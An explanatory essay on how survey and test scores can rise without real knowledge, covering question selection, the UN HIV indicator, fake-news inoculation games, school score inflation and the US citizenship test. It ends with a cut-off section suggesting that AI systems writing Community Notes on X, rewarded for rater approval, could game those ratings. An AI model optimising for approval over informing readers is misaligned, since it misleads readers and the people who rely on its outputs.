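### Lupia's objection to the standard questions

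Political scientists have argued about this for decades because they routinely measure political knowledge with a handful of questions, such as how long a US senator's term lasts or which party controls the House of Representatives. Many people can't answer them. In *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, Lupia objects that such measures rest on a "self-serving worldview" in which writers decide what voters should know from their own point of view and then mark voters down for not knowing it.

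Lupia considers voters competent if they make the decision they would have made with the best available information. They can often do that while knowing very little. Lupia had earlier studied complicated insurance proposals on California's 1988 ballot, and found that poorly informed voters who knew where the insurance industry stood voted much like well-informed ones. Those poorly informed voters would have failed a quiz on the details of the proposals.

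The economist Bryan Caplan, who heard Lupia present the case in a talk, was unimpressed. Lupia had spent about half of it arguing that correct answers to the standard questions are neither necessary nor sufficient for competence, and Caplan replied in Econlib (2009) that every serious researcher on the topic had long known this. (Another of Lupia's arguments, that people score better when they have more time or money at stake, had already drawn a reply from Caplan in Econlib (2006). It concerns effort, not the choice of questions.)

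A better defence of the standard questions is that people who know one political fact tend to know others. If so, a short quiz can rank individuals reasonably well even if none of its questions matters much. This answers Lupia only in part, because public accuracy is about how much people know, and a quiz that ranks them well can still be useless for measuring that. Adding ten easy questions, for example, would raise everyone's score but barely change the ranking.

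There is no standard quiz for measuring political knowledge. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) describe a "remarkable amount of diversity" in the kinds of questions researchers use. *Reconsidering the Construct Validity of “Political Knowledge”* reports that how much people seem to know about politics, compared with other subjects, depends heavily on the questions chosen, so a researcher's selection can make voters look either competent or ignorant.

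### Choosing by difficulty

The simplest way to raise a knowledge score is to ask easier questions. For example, people might average 55% on a pool of 40 questions. If a ministry drops the ten hardest, on which people average 25%, the average rises to 65% for the remaining 30, even though nobody has learned anything.

Hard questions may be ambiguous or out of date, so dropping them doesn't prove that the test designers acted in bad faith. Comparing both years' scores on only the 30 remaining questions would show no gain.

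### Choosing by whose errors the questions expose

Question choice can also decide which political side looks misinformed. The clearest example is a survey of Americans' grasp of economics by Zeljka Buturovic and Daniel Klein, who used eight questions from a 2008 poll. They marked people wrong for saying, among other things, that free trade leads to unemployment or that American companies exploit their workers in the Third World. The left did far worse than the right, and Klein announced the result in *The Wall Street Journal*.

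Critics pointed out that the questions mostly challenged left-wing positions. The economist David Ruccio called the survey rigged in *A Rigged Test*, his reply to the original article. The question about exploitation is particularly weak because the answer depends on what counts as exploitation.

The researchers then tested the objection with a new survey, described in *Economic Enlightenment Revisited* (Buturovic and Klein, 2011). It added nine questions, all chosen to challenge conservative or libertarian positions. One question was whether both parties to a voluntary transaction necessarily end up better off, and agreeing was counted as wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong answers. The figures for the original questions come from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSJ columnist*, and those for the new ones from Reason's *It's Confirmation Bias All the Way Down*.

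| Group | Wrong out of the original 8 | Wrong out of the new 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive or very liberal | 5.26 | 2.00 |
| Very conservative | 1.30 | 4.57 |
| Libertarian | 1.38 | 3.82 |

Each group did relatively badly on the questions that challenged its own side. Klein retracted the original conclusion and wrote, as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, that the proper inference was "not that one group is more enlightened, or less".

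If the two columns are added together, which group does better depends on the mix of questions. On these averages, the very conservative group gives about 0.5 fewer wrong answers than the progressive group per original question, but a little under 0.3 more per new question. A quiz with four original questions for every seven new ones would therefore produce a tie, and whoever sets the proportions can produce any result between the two columns. Using equal numbers of questions against each side doesn't solve this, because the questions against one side may be harder.

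There is no sign that Buturovic and Klein set out to make the left look bad. They seem not to have noticed that their questions favored one side. This is more worrying than deliberate bias, because it suggests that honest researchers may not choose a fair set of questions without help.

### Choosing by what has just been publicised

Health agencies naturally ask about the claims their campaigns addressed. Suppose 100 false claims about vaccines are circulating and half the public rejects each one. A campaign addresses five, and the share rejecting each of those rises to 80%. A survey about the five would show an average gain of 30 points, while a survey about all 100 would show a gain of 1.5 points.

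The 30 points are a good measure of whether the campaign got its message across, but they are misleading when the agency reports them as a rise in what the public knows about vaccines. A newspaper's weekly news quiz has a milder version of the same problem, since it mostly measures who has read the newspaper.

### Surveys built to reveal ignorance

Some organisations choose questions because people get them wrong. In 2017 Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes statistics on global development, put 12 questions with three options each to about 12,000 people in 14 countries. They got an average of 2.2 right, whereas random guessing would have averaged four. Only 7% knew that the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost halved over 20 years.

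A score below chance suggests that people hold mistaken beliefs, not just that they lack information. But for most of Gapminder's 12 questions, the correct answer was also the most hopeful one, so someone who always picked the gloomiest option would score close to zero. The same person could score close to 100% on a test about obesity, plastic waste and carbon emissions. Gapminder also asked a thirteenth question, whether experts expect the climate to get warmer, and 86% of people got it right. Counting it would have raised the average score from 18% to about 24%.

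The *Perils of Perception* surveys, run by the pollster Ipsos, ask people to estimate numbers. In 2014 Americans guessed on average that 24% of teenage girls give birth each year, when the true figure was about 3%. The French guessed that 31% of their population was Muslim, when it was about 8%.

Alarming news coverage may explain some of these errors, but the psychologists David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argued in 2018 that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to shift their guesses towards the middle of the scale, whatever the subject, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. In the same Ipsos survey, for example, the British guessed that 39% of the population was Christian, when the figure was 59%. A survey that asked mainly about small minorities would make the public look obsessed with minorities even if people were merely bad at estimating percentages.

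Both surveys are useful for finding misconceptions worth correcting, but they are poor measures of public accuracy because their designers look for questions with surprising answers. They would also be poor at tracking progress if the designers retired each question once most people knew the answer, because the public could learn something every year and still score badly on every new edition.

### What young people know about HIV

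The United Nations has used a knowledge score as an official indicator for more than two decades. In June 2001 its General Assembly set a target that at least 90% of people aged 15 to 24 by 2005, and at least 95% by 2010, should have access to the information, education and services they needed to protect themselves from HIV. Access is hard to measure, so the UN tracked progress partly by asking young people what they knew about HIV.

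UNAIDS's *Young people*, an entry in the indicator register of the UN's HIV programme, sets out five questions:

1. Does it reduce the risk of HIV to have sex with only one partner, who is uninfected and has no other partners?
2. Does it reduce the risk to use a condom every time?
3. Can someone who looks healthy have HIV?
4. Can mosquito bites transmit HIV?
5. Can sharing food with an infected person transmit it?

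The correct answers are yes to the first three and no to the last two. The indicator is the share of all young people who get all five right. "Don't know" counts as wrong, and people who have never heard of HIV stay in the denominator.

The share of people who answer all five questions correctly is a demanding measure. If 80% of people answered each question correctly, and getting one right had no bearing on the others, only 33% would get all five. In practice, people who know one answer are more likely to know the rest, which raises the figure, but it can still be low when each fact is fairly widely known.

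Countries can't change the first three questions, but they may replace the last two with the most common misconceptions in their own population. UNAIDS suggests asking whether people can catch HIV from a handshake or by supernatural means. This flexibility is useful because a question about mosquitoes measures very little in a country where hardly anyone believes they spread HIV.

Letting countries choose the last two of the five HIV questions gives them some room to change the score, which is the share of people who answer all five correctly. Suppose 85% of young people get each of the first three questions right, 65% know that mosquitoes don't transmit HIV, and 75% know that sharing food doesn't. If the answers are independent, the score is 30%. Replacing the last two questions with ones that 90% of people get right raises it to 50%. UNAIDS tells countries to choose the most common misconceptions,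 which should make the questions harder, but a ministry could pick an uncommon one and call it common.

Even if a country follows the rule faithfully, its score may fall after a successful campaign. If a campaign persuades almost everyone that mosquitoes are harmless in this respect, the country should replace that question with one about whatever is now the most common misconception, which fewer people may answer correctly.

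There seems to be no documented case of a country choosing easier questions to improve its figure, so the evidence shows only an opportunity. The results also make widespread gaming unlikely. In 2008 UNAIDS reported survey data from 64 countries in which about 40% of young men and 38% of young women answered correctly, and later global figures have stayed closer to a third. If governments were trying to inflate the score, they were not very good at it. UNAIDS also requires countries to report the score for each question, so an outsider could spot a replacement that nearly everyone gets right. And most of the data come from standardised international household surveys, which leave a health ministry less freedom than a questionnaire of its own would. (Since the questions and answers are public, teaching young people to recite them would be easier than changing them.)

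UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Monitoring 2022* (2021) still listed the indicator, as number 1.16, but it is not among those that countries report globally under *Global AIDS Monitoring 2026* (2026). UNAIDS revised the list to fit new targets for 2030, at a time when HIV programmes had less funding and fewer staff. The remaining prevention indicators are mostly about supplies and behaviour, such as condoms, preventive medicine and clean needles. These are arguably closer to the UN's ultimate goal of fewer infections. Nothing suggests that UNAIDS dropped the indicator because its target was being missed.

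### Discernment and suspicion

Tests of whether people can spot false headlines also draw on a pool of items, and the share of false headlines in that pool can matter as much as which headlines it contains. Someone can do well by telling true headlines from false ones, or simply by distrusting everything.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between discernment, which is the ability to tell true statements from false ones, and response bias, which is a general readiness to say "true" or "false" whatever the statement. The theory assumes that each headline gives a reader some impression of truth, which varies a good deal but is stronger on average for true headlines. The reader accepts a headline if this impression exceeds some threshold. Better discernment means that the impressions from true and false headlines overlap less, while moving the threshold can change response bias.

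The usual measure of discernment is

d-prime = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d-prime of zero means that the reader can't tell true from false at all.

Suppose that before a training course people accept 70% of true headlines and reject 60% of false ones, and that afterwards they accept 55% of true headlines and reject 75% of false ones. An organiser who reported only the rejection rates could say that detection of fake news had risen by 15 percentage points. But people have mostly become more suspicious of all headlines, and their ability to tell true from false, as measured by d-prime, has barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.80.

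What this does to the overall score depends on the mix of headlines:

| Share of headlines that are true | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 71% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 95% | 69.5% | 56% |

The same course raises scores on a test where four in five headlines are false, leaves them unchanged on a test that is half true and half false, and lowers them on a test that resembles most people's news. When 95% of headlines are true, the course leads people to reject 19 additional true headlines for every additional false one. That could still be worthwhile if believing a false story were more than 19 times as harmful as dismissing a true one, which may hold for a few dangerous medical claims but hardly for news in general.

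Comparing how far belief falls in true and false headlines doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose people who accept 90% of true headlines and 68% of false ones become more cautious, with no change in d-prime. They might then accept 66% and 34%. Belief in false headlines would have fallen by 34 points and belief in true ones by 24, which looks like better discernment but comes entirely from a higher threshold for accepting headlines.

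### The dispute over fake-news games

This distinction has caused a long argument about *Bad News*, a free online game in which players pose as producers of fake news and try to win followers. The game is based on inoculation, the idea that practising the tricks of misinformation in a weakened form helps people recognise them later. People have played it more than a million times. The British government and the World Health Organization supported *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19.

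Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Some of the researchers paid little attention to true headlines. One test used 18 false headlines and three true ones, and its researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis. With that mix, the training course in the example above would raise the overall score by about 11 points, or by 15 without the true headlines.

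*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five studies of the two games. It replaced d-prime with a measure that needs fewer assumptions, which is roughly the chance that someone rates a random true headline above a random false one. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. The reanalysis then pooled eight groups who had played one of the games and five control groups, who had played *Tetris* or done nothing.

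Discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Response bias shifted towards "false" by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically significant difference. The games had apparently made people more suspicious without making them noticeably better at telling true from false. But the results don't rule out a useful improvement in discernment, because the 95% interval for the difference of 0.08 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4.

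In the largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, discernment did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91. But its researchers had written the false headlines themselves, while the true ones were about well-known events, so players had little doubt about the true headlines before or after the game. A general increase in suspicion would therefore mainly affect the ratings of the false ones. In a study of *Go Viral!*, discernment had improved a week after the game, but it had also improved among people who had played *Tetris*, probably because the follow-up test used easier headlines.

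New experiments supported the same conclusion. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of Canadian students repeat one of the original studies with more true tweets. Among the 353 participants, playing the game reduced belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51, and had no detectable effect on discernment.

A study of 1,002 people in India seemed to be an exception, because their discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But they all saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. Discernment did not improve significantly, and response bias did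 not change. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect the size of the original one, though not a very small one.

Researchers connected with the games have responded in two ways. One was to improve the training. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that tell players whether they judged a headline correctly. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one experiment, discernment rose by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations among players who did the exercises, but not among those who only played the game. Players who did the exercises also became less suspicious than the others.

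The other answer was a much larger reanalysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and short videos consistently improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis.

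The larger reanalysis is the strongest evidence so far that inoculation improves discernment, because it has far more data and uses the method the critics asked for. One of its authors, Sander van der Linden, helped to create *Bad News*, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also have a published position to defend, and anyone can check the statistics. A more serious concern is that pooling more studies doesn't correct a flaw that many of them share. If the true headlines were often easier than the false ones, or the later headlines easier than the earlier ones, the average would still overstate the benefit of inoculation. The larger reanalysis also includes videos, unlike the smaller one, so inoculation could work on average even if the original *Bad News* game does little.

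Researchers still disagree about whether inoculation games improve discernment or increase scepticism of all news, according to *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that cites both sides. The distinction is now prominent enough to appear in the title of *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026). On balance, inoculation probably improves discernment a little, and some versions also make people more suspicious. The early headline scores exaggerated the benefit because they gave so little weight to true news.

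That is better evidence than the HIV indicator provides, because here a score rose among people whose discernment had barely changed. It counts as gaming, though nobody has shown that the researchers intended it. A fairer test would use equally difficult true and false headlines, swap the sets between participants, and include a control group. It would also report the results for true and false headlines separately, so that anyone could work out the score for whatever mix of news people actually see.

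## Learning the answers without the knowledge

The fake-news games raised one kind of score by making players more suspicious. An older way to raise a score is to teach people the answers. Recitation is correctly answering a question known in advance without having the understanding it was meant to detect. The same answer can therefore be knowledge in one survey and recitation in another, if the surveys ask the question for different purposes.

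### When reciting counts as knowing

Suppose Nadia learns from a list that the United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803, and learns nothing else about the purchase. Her belief is true and came from an accurate source, so most philosophers would agree that she knows this fact. If a survey is meant only to measure whether people know it, her answer should count as correct. But survey designers rarely care about a single purchase. They ask about it because people who know it, unlike Nadia, usually know more about how the country grew.

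Paul has noticed that survey questions about vaccines are mostly about false scares, so he answers "no" to all of them. He gets full marks when the questions are whether vaccines cause autism, contain microchips or change your DNA. But he would also say no if he were asked whether a flu vaccine can cause a sore arm. Even if he believes his answers, they are true only because of which questions came up, and under most theories of knowledge, a belief that is true by this sort of luck doesn't count as knowledge. Knowledge can come from following a rule, as it does in multiplication, but the rule for multiplication also works on problems that nobody has set yet.

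Being unable to explain an answer is poor evidence that someone is merely reciting it. Ruth believes that mosquitoes don't transmit HIV. She learned this from a nurse and can't explain why it's true, but nearly everyone's knowledge of medicine rests on somebody else's word. If the nurse is reliable, and Ruth would have believed the opposite had the nurse said it, her belief follows the truth about as well as most people's do.

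These cases suggest four checks:

1. Rephrase the question. Someone who has learned only "1803: Louisiana" may not be able to say which country sold it.
2. Ask for something that follows from the fact. Louisiana can't have been part of the United States in 1790 if the United States bought it in 1803. Paul's rule fails a version of this check as soon as the right answer is yes.
3. Ask again after several months, without warning. Crammed answers tend to fade.
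4. Look at a decision that depends on the fact. Ruth passes if she isn't afraid to sit outside in the evening with a neighbour who has HIV.

People who know the fact can still fail any of these checks. An inference may require other knowledge, everyone forgets things, and decisions depend on what people want as well as what they believe. One failed check is therefore weak evidence that a person learned only the answer. The evidence is much stronger when a whole group does well on the published questions and badly on the checks.

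Rephrasing also gives a rough estimate of how common recitation is. Let k be the share of people who know the fact and m the share who can only recite the published answer. Everyone else guesses, with a chance g of being right, and the reciters have to guess too when the wording changes. The shares answering correctly are then

published question: c = k + m + (1 − k − m)g

rephrased question: r = k + (1 − k)g

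and subtracting one from the other gives

m = (c − r) / (1 − g).

If 80% of people get the published versions of four-option questions right but only 65% get the rephrased ones right, about 53% know the fact and another 20% have only memorized the answer. This assumes that people guess at random when they don't know the answer, and that the rephrased questions are no harder than the originals. Researchers can check the difficulty by giving both versions to people who have seen neither.

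### Score inflation in American schools

The best evidence comes from schools, where researchers have given children an unfamiliar test of a subject their usual test already covers. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that took part anonymously. In 1986 the district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, to another, Test B. It published every school's results, and its staff felt pressure to improve them. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 children in 36 schools.

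The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents, where each tenth of a point is a month of schooling. A score of 3.7 is average for a child in the seventh month of third grade, when the district held its tests.

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
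| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

When Test B replaced the old test, scores fell by about half a school year, partly because Test B had more recent and harder norms. They then recovered. Over the same period, scores on the old test, which the schools had stopped preparing for, fell by about four months. Anyone who saw only the district's figures would have missed this decline and concluded that the schools were improving. When the researchers put both 1990 results on similar norms, the gap between the two tests was six months.

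About 750 children took both tests in 1990, so the researchers could also compare each child's scores. The median child was at the 67th percentile nationally in mathematics on Test B and at the 51st on Test C. In vocabulary the drop was from the 48th percentile to the 35th, while in reading it was only from the 42nd to the 38th. The highest scores deserved the least trust. One school's median on Test B was 8.4, a level expected of eighth-graders, while no school's median on Test C was above 5.1. (Some of that difference comes from the way Test B's scale stretches at the top.)

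Koretz and colleagues tested whether the whole gap might exist because children don't try very hard on a test that doesn't count. They gave about 135 children a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, and the scores were within two percentile points of the children's official ones. Low motivation therefore explains little of the gap, unless the extra practice happened to cancel out its effect. The result also suggests that the children hadn't memorised the answers to particular questions. They had learned mathematics in the form used on Test B, which is more than recitation but less than the public would assume from the scores.

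*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the case for score inflation depends heavily on one study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The objection is fair because nobody can repeat the study.

Public data from Texas make it possible to partly check whether higher test scores reflect more knowledge. Students had to pass the state's test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluation and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the rise with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students. NAEP is a good audit measure because teachers and students gain nothing from the results.

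Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on the national one. For Black and Hispanic students, scores rose by as much as 0.49 on the state test but only 0.15 on the national one. A gain of 0.49 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 69th, while a gain of 0.15 would move them to the 56th. Scores on the national reading test rose by similar amounts across the country, so even the smaller gain may have had nothing to do with Texas's policies.

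The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On the national test, the gap in reading between white and Black fourth-graders was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On the state test it was about half that and shrinking. Some of the difference could be because the state test was too easy, leaving the best students no room to improve. But that would have held down the state's gains, so it can't explain why they were larger than the national ones.

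Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, although the state test showed even larger gains. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict between Klein and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation RAND, and an earlier, more favourable RAND study. Both studies judged Texas by the national test, so their disagreement doesn't make the state's own figures more credible.

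The cause of the inflation is less certain. The state released its questions after each round of testing, and the next year's questions were similar, so practicing on old tests would have raised scores. Teachers in Texas reported spending a great deal of time on test preparation. Klein and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it.

### What carries over to surveys

Large-scale recitation of a long list of answers is much less likely in a survey than in a classroom. A pupil in Texas had a diploma at stake, while someone who answers a health ministry's survey gains nothing by being right. A teacher also had the same children for a whole year, but the ministry doesn't know whom the pollster will call, so it would have to teach the answers to nearly everyone to raise its score that way. The 16-point gap in the median child's mathematics percentile therefore can't be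 used to estimate the size of the problem in surveys.

Institutions also have an incentive to narrow what people learn, because they may have as much at stake as a school does. A ministry that knows which facts a survey covers can put those facts on its posters, as any health ministry could with the United Nations' five HIV questions. The posters would have only a small effect on each person, but people don't need to learn much to change a five-question score.

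In schools, a lack of effort on the unfamiliar test could be mistaken for score inflation. This is less of a problem in surveys, because respondents have no more reason to try on the official questions than on the rephrased ones. Low effort should therefore lower both scores by similar amounts and have little effect on the difference between them.

### The American citizenship test

Immigrants who apply for American citizenship have a great deal at stake, and the law requires them to show "knowledge and understanding" of American history and government. According to USCIS (2025), the agency that runs the test, an immigration commissioner stressed in the 1930s that examinations should test attachment to the principles of the Constitution rather than memory for facts. But the agency publishes every question applicants may be asked, along with the answers.

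US Citizenship and Immigration Services lengthened the naturalization civics test in December 2020, returned to the 2008 version a few months later after a change of president, and revived the longer test for people who apply on or after 20 October 2025. About three-quarters of the longer test's content comes from the 2008 version. Officers now stop the test as soon as an applicant has passed or failed.

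| | 2008 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 100 | 128 |
| Questions asked | up to 10 | up to 20 |
| Correct answers needed | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of passing after learning half the list | 37% | 23% |
| Chance of passing after learning four-fifths of it | 97% | 99% |

The last two rows assume that the officer picks questions at random and that the applicant can't answer any of the others. The pass mark is 60% in both versions, so the longer test mainly reduces the role of luck. It is harder for people who have learned half the answers and slightly easier for people who have learned most of them. (Applicants aged 65 or over who have been permanent residents for at least 20 years need to study only 20 questions.)

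The agency's director had called the earlier test "just too easy", according to a letter of protest published by the Office of Senator Hirono (2025). But making the test harder does not address recitation, because an applicant can memorise 128 answers in the same way as 100, and neither version includes follow-up questions that would distinguish Nadia from someone who has studied the period.

Memorising the list may be good enough for some purposes. USCIS also describes the test as a way for applicants to show commitment, and learning 128 answers in a second language takes commitment. Kang (2026), in *U.S. Citizenship Test Changes Could Raise Bar*, reports that the agency planned to propose new standards for English and civics in December 2026 and might let outside organisations run the test, but had not said whether the questions would change.

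Schools then began using the list. The Joe Foss Institute, an advocacy group, campaigned for states to require the test for graduation, prompted by evidence that most native-born Americans would fail it. That evidence was a little unfair to the native-born, since it compared people who had never seen the list with people who had studied it. In 2015 Arizona became the first state to pass such a law. By late 2024, 15 states required students to take a test drawn from the citizenship questions or closely modelled on them, and 13 of these required them to pass, according to *State Civics Requirements in 2024* (Craiutu and Ngalande, 2024).

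Many legislatures rejected the idea. According to the Education Commission of the States' *The Civics Education Initiative 2015-2017*, opponents pointed out that the test was not designed for high schools, and worried that it would reduce civics to memorising 100 facts.

The rules in some states make a pass nearly meaningless as a measure of knowledge. Arkansas and Kentucky let students retake the test as often as they need to. A student with a 30% chance of passing each time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even without learning anything in between. In Idaho, students can start trying in seventh grade, and each district sets its own format and pass mark. Nevada leaves the pass mark to the schools. Indiana doesn't require a pass, but its schools must report how many students reach 60% and how many of those do so on the first attempt, which is more informative than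 a final pass rate.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these laws raised civic knowledge. The nearest evidence concerns earlier state civics exams. In *Testing Civics*, Campbell and Niemi used national assessment data from 2006 and 2010 to test whether such exams increase knowledge, particularly when students must pass to graduate, and whether they most help Latinos and immigrants, who may hear less about American politics at home. According to the summary in *The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education* (Jung and Gopalan, 2023), students who had taken civics exams knew more, and the difference was especially clear among Latinos.

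This is encouraging because the students showed their knowledge on a different test from the one their state required, so they probably weren't just reciting memorized answers. But it is a correlation, and states that require civics exams may also teach civics better. The required exams were also not the citizenship test, whose answers anyone can download.

Jung and Gopalan studied voting, which supporters of the laws had hoped to increase. They compared 15 states that had adopted the test with 34 that hadn't, using survey data on 36,627 citizens aged 18 to 22 across the presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. The estimated effect on turnout was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −4.5 to 4.2). A modest benefit remains possible, because only one of those elections came after the laws took effect and some of the people surveyed had left school too early to take the test.

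In any case, the result is weak evidence that students were only reciting the answers. The decision to vote hardly depends on the facts in the test, which include the names of the country's longest rivers, so a student could understand every answer and still see no reason to vote.

### Answers that change while beliefs stay the same

Unlike students who recite, survey respondents can give better answers without having learned anything, because people don't always say what they believe.

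For *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. In one experiment, offering some participants the chance to win a gift card for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by more than half. In another, small payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60%, and adding a smaller payment for "don't know" reduced it by about 80%. If 70% of one party and 30% of the other gave the answer that flattered the first party, the 40-point gap would fall to 16 points with payments for correct answers alone and to 8 with both payments. *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), by Prior, Sood and Khanna, also found that payments brought partisans' reports of economic conditions closer together, as did an unpaid on-screen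 appeal to answer accurately.

One reading is that people knew the truth all along and gave answers that favored their side. Prior and colleagues lean toward this reading, arguing that many partisans treat a factual question as an invitation to give an opinion unless someone gives them a reason not to. If so, ordinary surveys understate public accuracy.

But people may also not have known the answers. Someone who doesn't know whether unemployment rose under a president loses nothing by giving their party's answer in an unpaid survey, and stops when a wrong answer costs money. The extra effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that this was common. If so, what looked like disagreement in the unpaid survey was ignorance, and public accuracy was low all along.

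The payments could also have introduced an error. A respondent who distrusts government statistics can still work out which figure the researchers will mark as correct and give it for the money. Paid answers would then overstate the accuracy of respondents' beliefs.

Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the emptier photograph, compared with about 2% of Hillary Clinton's. Ignorance can hardly explain this, since the answer was in front of them. But Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, looked for the same behaviour on political rumours and found little of it, so most people who endorsed a rumour seem to have believed it. Together, the studies weakly suggest that cheering matters most when the truth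 is obvious, and that guessing explains more of the gap on obscure economic statistics.

On any of these readings, a score can change because the reward for answering carefully has changed. A ministry could report higher public accuracy and less polarisation after adding a small prize to its survey, or just a line asking people to think hard. Scores from two years can be compared fairly only if the survey conditions stayed the same.

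Moving a survey online can also raise scores without raising knowledge, because people look up the answers. Clifford and Jerit (2014) randomly assigned students to fill in a questionnaire in a laboratory or online, and the online group did better on questions about politics, apparently because some of them had looked up answers. They later found (2016) that asking respondents to promise not to look anything up was among the more effective remedies. Researchers can also detect lookups by including a question so obscure that almost nobody could answer it from memory and counting how many people get it right.

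Payments make this worse, since they reward searching as well as honesty. A short time limit helps, although it penalises slow readers.

Looking something up is not a bad habit, and a respondent who does it relies on a source, much as Ruth relies on a nurse. But Ruth already had her belief when the interviewer asked. A respondent who searches for the answer has shown they can find it, which is useful only if they would also have searched before forwarding a rumour or refusing a vaccine. Researchers can use a survey to measure that ability if they say so and let everyone search, but they shouldn't count the result as knowledge people already had.

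### Beliefs that change without changing anything else

Conversely, people can come to believe something true without changing their other attitudes. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In one, participants read about Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising, and some also saw official statistics showing a long-term fall. In another, the researchers used unemployment figures to correct Trump's debate claim that jobs were leaving Ohio and Michigan. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no detectable effect on how favourably people viewed Trump.

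If the purpose of fact-checking is public accuracy, this was a success. People's beliefs became more accurate, which is all the measure is meant to track. A funder who wanted voters to punish candidates for false claims would be disappointed, but that goal needs its own measure. The goal is also more partisan, and a fact-checking organisation that adopted it would have trouble keeping the trust of the candidate's supporters.

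These voters may still have been rational. Someone who supports a candidate for their views on abortion or taxes has little reason to switch after learning that one claim about crime was wrong, particularly if they already assumed that politicians exaggerate. The fourth check is about decisions that depend on the fact, and choosing a president depends on many other things.

A more serious doubt is whether participants believed the correct figures at all. They answered soon after seeing them, so some may have been repeating what they had just read. We can't tell from their attitudes towards Trump, which might well have stayed the same either way. A better test would be to ask the participants some months later whether crime had risen, or whether their own town needed more police. Whoever they voted for, the people who had seen the statistics would have learned something if they still gave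 more accurate answers about crime and were less keen on extra police.

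## AI systems rewarded for notes that people rate helpful

AI systems rewarded according to people's ratings can raise those ratings much as teachers can raise scores by preparing pupils for one particular test. The best current example is Community Notes on X, which shows a user's note on a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been writing these notes, and X lets them write more if people rate their notes well. X therefore rewards the AI systems for raters' approval, although the notes are meant to leave readers better informed.

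### How a note gets its score

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings on the platform, using the equation

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater generally is. The two factors represent viewpoint. The algorithm isn't given raters' political leanings, but it can infer them from which raters tend to agree. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the rater factor closely follows political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above. The note intercept measures the approval that isn't explained by generosity or viewpoint. X generally shows a note if its intercept is above 0.40.

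In this example, the overall mean is 0.17, about the real value, and raters are of average generosity, with a factor of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If everyone rates a note helpful, its intercept is 0.83. If only the left rates it helpful, the best fit is an intercept of 0.33 and a note factor of −0.5, so the note stays hidden.

If only left-leaning raters rate a note and all of them like it, the ratings can't show whether it is good or just left-wing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. The algorithm therefore attributes most of the support to viewpoint, and the note's intercept is only about 0.14.

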